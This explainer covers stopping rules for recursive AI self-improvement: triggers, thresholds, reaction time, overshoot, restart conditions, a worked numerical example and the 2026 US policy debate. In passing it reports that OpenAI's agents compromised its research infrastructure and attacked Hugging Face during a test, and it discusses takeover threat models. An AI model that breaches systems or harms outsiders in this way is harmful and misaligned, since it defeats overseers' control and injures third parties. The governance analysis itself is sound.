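# Stopping conditions for self-improving AI: when to halt or slow the process, and what each rule trades away

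## What a stopping condition for self-improving AI is

A stopping condition for self-improving AI is a rule for when developers must halt or slow the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the better systems it produces speed up the next round. Whoever writes the rule must decide what observation triggers it, who gives the order, and what must be true before the work may continue.

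The idea of self-improving AI is old and was long purely theoretical, but the large AI companies now publish figures on it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach the extreme form of the process safely, and it also reports strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause work on the most capable systems. Neither statement specifies when that work should be slowed or paused.

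### From Good's argument to a range of practices

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Gizmodo calls this a "simple and elegant proof", but it falls short of a proof because an explosion depends on how long each machine takes to build, which Good's premises don't establish. They only give a reason to expect that each machine will be followed by a better one.

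Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out that proviso when they quote him. Yet his paper opens with a reason for haste, the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and the proviso doesn't specify what to look for or when to stop.

Later writers often compared the process to the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, where fission grows exponentially once the neutrons multiply by a factor greater than 1. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, thought the comparison misleading because neutrons physically multiply by themselves, whereas an intelligence score is a measurement that somebody has to carry out. Confirming that a new version of a chess program is 1 percent better than the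 old one takes more than 10,000 games between them, or about a day on a home computer. Turchin expected such testing to grow with the complexity of the system and slow the loop down. He also expected diminishing returns on each of the levels where improvement can happen (hardware, learning, code, goals), but thought small gains on many levels could multiply into a mild form of superintelligence even without recursion. If he is right, a rule triggered only by a closed loop could miss a good deal of progress.

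Current practices fall along a range, and companies have moved along it gradually. Anthropic divides its own history into stages. Its staff wrote all the code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents (AI systems that use software tools over many steps) write and edit whole files. Agents can now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic labels "closing the loop" and dates "20XX?", AI systems build and train their own successors.

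Anthropic keeps the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage. Here RSI covers the whole range, and full RSI means the far end, where AI builds its successors with no human intervention or understanding. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a working group at an event held by the nonprofit FAR.AI. The group had to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. It could include a process in which people still do some of the steps and the whole merely runs much faster. Conitzer observes that RSI in this sense already seems to be under way. The term could also mean that AI does everything except supply the hardware and approve the next step, in which case people might go on approving steps long after they had stopped understanding them.

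One way to place a practice on the range is by who checks the improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort 1,250 research papers partly by this question. In some systems, a person reviews each change. In others, an automatic signal, such as a test suite or a proof checker, decides what counts as better, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers fall into the second group. Most also concern what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system would also rewrite the standard. Chen and colleagues warn that the survey is a weak guide to practice at the leading AI companies, because outsiders see only what those companies choose to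 publish.

### Where the process stands in late 2026

The most frequently quoted figure is Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic, which was more than 80 percent as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code is only one part of AI research, so neither number is enough to place the company precisely on the range.

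Anthropic has since built an index for that purpose, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it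 without a person.

OpenAI's account is similar. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

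It is hard to tell from the evidence so far how long people will keep setting the direction. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between a known floor and a known ceiling in performance in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. A judge model preferred the best model's suggestion 64 percent of the time. On a separate set of moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20 percent of the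 time, which is a more cautious guide to whether a model could take over choosing the direction.

These figures are all shares of work or scores on tasks. A stopping condition will usually depend instead on the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. The closest thing to an outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff examined Anthropic from the inside. They found development running about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure is not a research speed-up, because AI was already helping in both periods. Outsiders can hardly check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment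 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### The parts of a stopping condition

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made promises that sound like stopping conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. An outsider cannot tell from either promise what evidence would count, how quickly the company would act on it, or what would let the company resume. Anthropic itself writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and a complete rule needs a few more parts.

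The trigger is the observation that activates the rule. If the observation is a quantity, the rule also needs a threshold, the value at which it takes effect. In a hypothetical example, a regulator could watch Anthropic's automation index and act when Claude leads half of the research. Many proposals instead use a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or halt. Some triggers, such as an accident, involve no number. AI research advances in small steps, so any threshold will look somewhat arbitrary to the people who work on either side of it. Conitzer points out that the choice between starting RSI and refraining may not be sharp in itself, but that people can make it sharp by defining a red line.

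The next part of a stopping condition is the action developers take, which can be to halt, slow down, or redirect their work. OpenAI did some of each in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service on which it trained its models, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 7 it restricted work on one model, Astra, because early evidence pointed to dangerous skill in cyberattacks. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Computing power for other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, because researchers had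 found other uses for the machines. Restricting one model can therefore leave the total amount of research almost unchanged, so a rule meant to slow the whole process has to specify what happens to the computing power it frees.

The decision-maker is whoever has the authority to order the action and declare it over. At OpenAI that summer, the company itself filled this role: it found the problem, judged it and acted on it. Amodei wants legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full RSI, and such a law would move part of the decision outside the company. The choice of decision-maker also affects the reaction time, which is the time between the trigger and the process stopping or slowing. A company can switch off its own service in hours, but a government will probably need far longer if it must first obtain the evidence, agree on what it means and issue an order.

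Research continues during the reaction time, and any progress past the intended stopping point is overshoot. A rough measure of overshoot is the reaction time multiplied by the research speed-up. A two-month delay allows four months of human-speed research at a speed-up of 2, and sixteen months at a speed-up of 8.

Setting the threshold lower can reduce the danger from overshoot, because the process stops well before the point that matters. But it also causes more false alarms, which are stops ordered when continuing would have been safe. Each false alarm delays research and whatever benefits it would have brought. No threshold eliminates both problems, but a shorter reaction time or a better measurement can ease one without worsening the other.

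The last part is the restart condition, which sets out what must be true before a halted process may resume. This seems to be the hardest part to write. The working group that Conitzer joined spent two sessions on conditions for proceeding with RSI. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that included reducing the world's cyber vulnerabilities, making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer suspects that the conditions varied so widely because the participants had different outcomes in mind, from a stronger version of today's AI to something whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

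The rules that people have proposed fall into six families:

- With no stopping rule, developers carry on and deal with problems as they come up.
- Under a stop now, developers halt at once and restart only when someone has established that it is safe to do so.
- Under a threshold rule, developers halt when tests show a stated level of ability, unless they can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to train or use.
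- Under an incident rule, developers halt after an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it.
- Under a speed limit, developers never halt but work under a permanent restriction, such as a waiting period before a new model may help with research or a cap on the computing power that a company may spend on it.
- Under a forecast rule, developers halt or slow down when a prediction puts a threshold near, before any system has reached it.

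### A numerical example

A small example makes it possible to compare these rules on the same case. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and it forecasts nothing. A single developer builds a series of models, A, B, C, D and E. Model A is in use at month 0 and gives a research speed-up of 2. Each new model doubles the speed-up and goes to work on its successor the day it arrives. The time to build the next model is then

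months to next model = research needed ÷ research speed-up,

where the research needed is counted in months at human-only speed. Model B needs 12 such months, so with A's help it takes 6.

The example has two versions, which differ in how much research the later models need. In the accelerating version, every model needs 12 months of research. B speeds up research by a factor of 4, so C arrives after 3 more months, D one and a half months after that, and E about three weeks later. In the steady version, each model needs twice as much research as the last: 12 months for B, 24 for C, 48 for D and 96 for E. The speed-up also doubles with each model, so a new model arrives every 6 months.

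| Model | Research speed-up | Arrives, accelerating version | Arrives, steady version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | month 0 | month 0 |
| B | 4 | month 6 | month 6 |
| C | 8 | month 9 | month 12 |
| D | 16 | month 10.5 | month 18 |
| E | 32 | month 11.25 | month 24 |

In the accelerating version, each gap between models is half the one before. The gaps 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … add up to 12 months, so in theory an endless series of models would arrive within the year. No real process could do that, since experiments take time and computers are finite, and only the first few rows are worth taking at all seriously. Even the steady version reaches E after two years, while human researchers alone would have needed 12 + 24 + 48 + 96 = 180 months, or fifteen years.

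The two versions differ in the ratio of growth in research needed to growth in speed-up. Each gap equals the previous gap multiplied by this ratio, which is a half in the accelerating version and 1 in the steady one. If the research needed tripled with each model, the ratio would be 1.5 and progress would slow down even as AI help kept improving.

Someone who sees only the models and their dates cannot tell the accelerating version from the steady one until month 9. In both, model B arrives at month 6 with the same speed-up, and the developer spends the next three months working on C. If C appears at month 9, the process is accelerating, and D is six weeks away and E a little over two months away. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that, in the real process, extreme scenarios of an intelligence explosion may be difficult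 to detect or rule out in advance. Someone inside the company might be able to tell sooner from the progress on C, which at month 7.5 is half done in the accelerating version and a quarter done in the steady one. But measuring that progress requires knowing how much research C will need in total, which a developer seldom knows before the model is finished.

The example also quantifies the two errors. Suppose someone orders a stop at month 9 and the reaction time is two months. In the steady version, the developer completes another 8 months' worth of human-speed research in that time and finishes no new model. In the accelerating version, it completes 20 months' worth, finishes model D, and is two-thines of the way through E when work stops. Now suppose people can check new models properly if one comes every six months, but not if one comes every six weeks. An order to stop at month 6 would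 then be right in the accelerating version and a false alarm in the steady one, even though the person giving it would have had the same record of models and dates in both.

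## No stopping rule: let the process run

A stop at month 6 of the steady version would be a false alarm, and the surest way to avoid such errors is to have no stopping rule. Most people who take this view still think that stopping is sometimes right. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). Huang and others reject a new law or industry-wide agreement that would set when companies should slow down.

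### The White House position

The US government holds roughly the same view. In September Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. President Trump answered that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A day later he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" the technology (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

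The same day, Trump and the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. "They have to self-police," he told reporters, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In December the signatories agreed to have an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls, and to hold a meeting of an independent board committee, by the end of January 2027. The companies could write a stopping condition into those standards, but none of the milestones CNA lists requires one.

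Congress may push harder from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses in the midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a stopping rule in federal law probably still needs Trump's signature.

### Whether the process will limit itself

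A stopping rule would be unnecessary if the process slowed down by itself. AI research needs chips and electricity, which take years to expand, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. According to Outlook Business, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, think chip fabrication, the growth of power grids and the bandwidth between machines may now constrain progress more than intelligence does. They still favour a temporary slowdown, and Clark has predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself on request.

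Natural limits could slow the process considerably. In the numerical example, if each model requires three times as much research as the last, the gaps between models grow from 6 months to 9, 13.5 and 20.25 months, and model E arrives after about four years. Researchers still disagree about how quickly returns diminish in practice.

A limit also has to take hold early enough for people to check each model. Suppose a chip shortage caps the speed-up in the accelerating version at 16, the level of model D. There is no longer an endless series of models within a year, but a new one still arrives about every three weeks (12 ÷ 16 months). With a cap of 4, one arrives every three months. If people need six months to check each model, the cap can be no higher than 2, the speed-up at which the example starts.

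Relying on physical limits also conflicts with the rest of the White House position, because the administration wants more data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed to soften local opposition to the centres by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants labs to limit themselves by committing most of their computing power to serving people rather than racing towards RSI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). That would slow the process, but a company can revise its own budget, and a minority of a very large stock of computers may still be enough for RSI.

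### Whether a stop hands the lead to a rival

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposes a moratorium because, he says, "China will overlap us". A halt restrains only those who comply with it, so a rival who continues can take the lead.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against a pause by citing the history of nuclear weapons, and concludes that "unilateral disarmament does not work". Five states had recognised arsenals when governments ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The essay credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping most allies from building their own weapons. It also argues that a treaty on AI hacking tools would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used such tools against Taiwanese government websites.

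Four new nuclear states in more than half a century don't prove that the treaty failed, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Hacking tools also differ from RSI because they have already spread, while few developers can yet run RSI at the frontier.

How much of its lead a country would lose by stopping depends on the length of the stop and the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a two-month stop would use up part of the lead and a two-year stop would probably lose it. If the United States is "leading by a lot," as Trump claims, a short stop would use up an even smaller share.

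The argument is strongest if the process accelerates. In the accelerating version, a rival two and a quarter months behind at month 11.25 is two whole models behind. But acceleration also leaves people the least time to check what they are building. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is true only if the winner can control the result. Altman made a similar point when he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness, as quoted in AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

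### Whether the regulator is the greater danger

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposes a legal waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He objected that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. According to the partisan news site Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never asks how to ensure that the officials who could shut it down are trustworthy too.

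Le Pogam also fears regulatory capture, in which companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares testing before release to a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects such testing to cause long delays and let China win.

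Sacks has since made the charge more specific. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the rules to cover models trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. The article puts frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks warns that a start-up could then face the full set of rules merely for adapting a freely downloadable model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

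If Sacks is right about the lobbying, this is a good objection to that threshold. It is a weaker objection to stopping rules in general, because legislators could set the line at 10²⁷ or cover only companies that spend heavily on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. One early critic replied that the regulator could change the thresholds later. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, answers that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone release any open model in all circumstances. That is true, but Le Pogam's worry remains, since any power strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless one.

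The government can already shut down models, and it does so without a rule. In June 2026 the White House imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. In *AI #173*, thezvi argues that the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix code, and that older models could find the same weaknesses. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem, which thezvi considers impossible without removing much of the model's coding ability.

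*AI #166*, by thezvi, reports that in April the White House in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to let roughly 70 more companies use Mythos, on top of the 50 or so that already could. One reason was that officials feared having too little use of the model themselves. Both decisions restricted the use of finished models and left research alone, but they show how officials can act when no law defines what counts as a danger. A written rule could limit officials as well as companies, provided that it also limited officials' emergency powers.

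### Whether to fix problems as they appear

Zuckerberg thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). He says people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and a company whose product causes harm faces "significant liability". He also predicts that trust and alignment will increasingly set models apart, and points out that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same.

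Past warnings give this view some support. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and a rule that halted research there would have delayed later systems that have helped with medicine and mathematics. Trump makes an economic version of the argument, warning against killing "the Golden Goose".

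A freeze would not remove the benefits of existing models. Amodei estimates that companies use only 5 or 10 percent of the technology's possible value, so they could keep finding uses for it during a freeze.

Customers can also punish only the faults they see. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor before any customer has used the new model, and a model that speeds up research is valuable to the company even if it is never sold. Harm may also fall on outsiders. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test rather than while serving a customer. Liability gives companies a reason to protect outsiders, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

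Fixing problems as they appear has worked fairly well for ordinary software, where engineers usually have time to repair one version before the next replaces it. Whether it works for self-improving AI depends on how much time engineers still have between versions.

### Who decides when there is no rule

When Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He admitted he could not see what they saw in their labs. Without a rule, the decision falls to the people who know most about the danger and have the most money at stake.

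Anthropic's latest delay shows how hard such decisions are to judge from outside. The company has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company will use the time to work on security and alignment, and that he will extend the delay if progress disappoints him. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. One critic on social media called it a missed schedule that Anthropic had rebranded as moral restraint. Outsiders have little to check either account against, because Anthropic had not said beforehand what would make it wait.

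Companies face commercial pressure not to pause alone, because their rivals would carry on. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, and its prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

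Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, doubts that the companies mean what they say. In June he called Anthropic's talk of a pause a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of its stock-market listing. The delay since then may have hurt the company, which is slight evidence against his view. But if he is right, there is also reason to distrust self-policing, because a company can promise to stop when necessary as easily as it can call for everyone to slow down.

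### The numerical example without a rule

In the steady version, having no stopping rule does no harm, because people have the six months they need to check each model. Any stop would only delay the later models.

In the accelerating version, someone still has to notice the danger and give an order. Suppose the reaction time is again two months, which is optimistic for decision-makers who have prepared no plan. To prevent model D, which arrives at month 10.5, they would have to act by month 8.5. But they can't detect the acceleration from the dates alone until C arrives at month 9. If they wait for D before reacting, their order takes effect at month 12.5, after every model in the table has arrived.

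A stop can prevent E only if it is ordered by month 9.25, about a week after C appears. Without an agreed trigger, people would have to recognise the acceleration, decide who has the authority to act, and order the stop within that week.

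## Stop now, and restart only when safety is established

Some people would avoid that one-week scramble by stopping at month 0. They think the present state of knowledge already justifies stopping, because companies are building systems that people might be unable to control, and nobody knows at what level of ability that would happen. In their view, a test score or an accident would add little to the case.

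### Why they would not wait for a signal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Since nobody can tell when development is just short of the danger, they would rather stop much too early than slightly too late.

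Stopping slightly too late could do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most AI disasters, even unprecedented ones. But superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, might take power permanently, and then nobody could correct the mistake. They also expect the hardest problems of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend, to appear only in systems about that capable.

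Alignment may also take a long time. The forecaster Eli Lifland writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that he and his colleagues don't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the safety research. If he is right, a short stop close to the danger would not be enough, and America's lead over China is far too short for a long one without an international agreement.

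The likelihood of disaster is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry would accept even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance lower. These are also estimates of the total risk, and a stop removes only the part that people can fix with more time.

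### The car in the fog

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's first essay on pacing amounted to slowing down to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he says he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50. Anthropic had by then promised to keep each new frontier model out of research on future models' capabilities for 14 days. If six more generations of Claude remain before the company can no longer stop its AI, he calculates, the promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

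The comparison to driving in fog makes slowing down look less useful than it is. A car at 50 km/h needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 90, and careful drivers in ordinary fog slow down until they can stop within the road they can see. For AI, the braking distance is the overshoot, and the visible road is the warning people get. Häggström's conclusion follows if the fog is so thick that no useful speed is slow enough. He thinks it is, but the comparison is not evidence for that.

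It also leaves out the benefits of driving, which Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, addresses with a second story. A taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with forty years left to live, that is an average loss of about 210,000 minutes to save five. AI could bring far larger benefits than five saved minutes, so the trade is less lopsided. The passengers also lose little by refusing, because they know the bridge will soon come down again, whereas nobody knows how long a halt to AI research would have to last.

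### What the plans would forbid

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is the most complete proposal for a stop. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Lifland works, calls this option Plan S. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of computing operations anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
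| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could still use existing models and develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The upper limit is far below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which already exceeds the limit. If frontier models now use about 10²⁷ operations, as OhmyNews reported, they exceed it a thousandfold.

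A limit on training alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of today's 10²⁷ runs after a little over six years. A single invention can also bring years of savings at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the number by a factor of about 7. The treaty would therefore also ban research towards superintelligence, although its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

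One of their assumptions may already be out of date. They wanted to stop before AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, because after that point a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. They wrote in November 2025, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. If that counts as substantial, a stop today would need intrusive rules on use, which the draft mostly tries to avoid.

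Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, has a shorter halt followed by a long period of slow progress. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a fictional history of the next decade or so, meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this history, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States and China make their deal in 2029 only because the story needs a date, and the project would like a similar deal soon.

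ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the stages of Plan A. In 2029 the United States and China halt the development of new models but keep using the old ones. From 2030 to 2035, an international consortium lets AI spread through the economy but holds its abilities at the level of top human experts. The ceiling stays until 2039 while researchers work on alignment, and governments relax it from 2040 if they have confirmed that this is safe. Semafor describes Plan A as a pause of "a couple of years", which can refer only to the opening halt, since the ceiling lasts much longer.

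Plan A raises two main objections to a complete and lasting pause, according to *Executive summary*, an account of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1. The first is that such a pause would probably fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps in worse political conditions. The second is that the longer the pause lasts, the greater the risk that somebody builds superintelligence in secret.

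But a collapse of Plan A could be worse still. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 while the world's computing power keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. If the deal then broke down, developers could start an intelligence explosion with 10,000 times the computing power. Plan S carries a milder form of this risk because it lets existing chips stay in use. The plan acknowledges that a country could break out quickly, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more.

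Because neither treaty exists, Lifland recommended in December 2026 pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating for Plan A or Plan S. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China and try to slow China down. The AI Futures Project calls this fallback Plan B.

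The pause has to cover research as well as large training runs. Lifland's group modelled Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by six weeks while its other research continues. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Häggström thinks a company should stop even if its competitors carry on, because he believes anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Lifland's fallback, Plan B, is more permissive because developers restart when diplomacy fails, whether or not anyone has learned to build the systems safely.

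### What would have to be true before a restart

Advocates of a stop agree that somebody must establish safety first, but they ask for different things. Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, describes a moratorium that lasts indefinitely or that nobody can lift without guarantees. Lifland wants high confidence. Scher and colleagues suggest these conditions, while leaving the details open:

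- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a cautious development project under global monitoring

They add that governments may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before anyone restarts.

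The first two conditions are hard to satisfy during a halt. Researchers could build up a record on existing models and small new ones, but if the hardest problems appear only in much stronger systems, they would learn little about those problems from that record. A consensus would have to include people who disagree today about whether there is a serious danger at all, and a few determined sceptics could block it. Under Plan A, researchers would get more relevant evidence by working for years with AI at the level of top human experts. But somebody must first build AI that strong and keep it under control, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of doing so.

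The FAR.AI working group of October 2026 faced a more basic difficulty. Its leader wanted specific, achievable conditions, but the list ranged from fewer cyber vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of alignment. Participants expected that developers would have to meet several conditions at once. Conitzer attributes the range to participants imagining different results. RSI might fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI, or it might take off, and he distinguishes three levels of outcome for that case.

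At the first level, AI is a far stronger version of what exists now. It easily breaks into computer systems and proves theorems, but can affect the physical world only through existing connections. Better cybersecurity would then be a sensible condition for restarting, including for the automated laboratories people are now building.

At the second, AI acts in the physical world on its own. It might run robot factories, build new ones and send out space probes, while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. One participant's condition, that the AI must not use such probes to take over most of the universe, makes sense only if the process gets at least this far.

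At the third level, people no longer understand what the AI is doing, even if it tries to consult them. Conitzer compares them to a dog whose owner asks whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner but cannot give useful advice about the move. Patching software would do almost nothing for people in that position, and asking them to approve each step would help little.

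So every restart condition depends on a forecast of what RSI will produce. Someone who expects the first level could reasonably restart once the world's computers are secure, while someone who fears the third would consider that largely irrelevant. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone would show that the second level is likely and the third is not. He notes that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* seems to predict something fairly modest, since it says that elections and long-term drug studies would still take as long as they do now.

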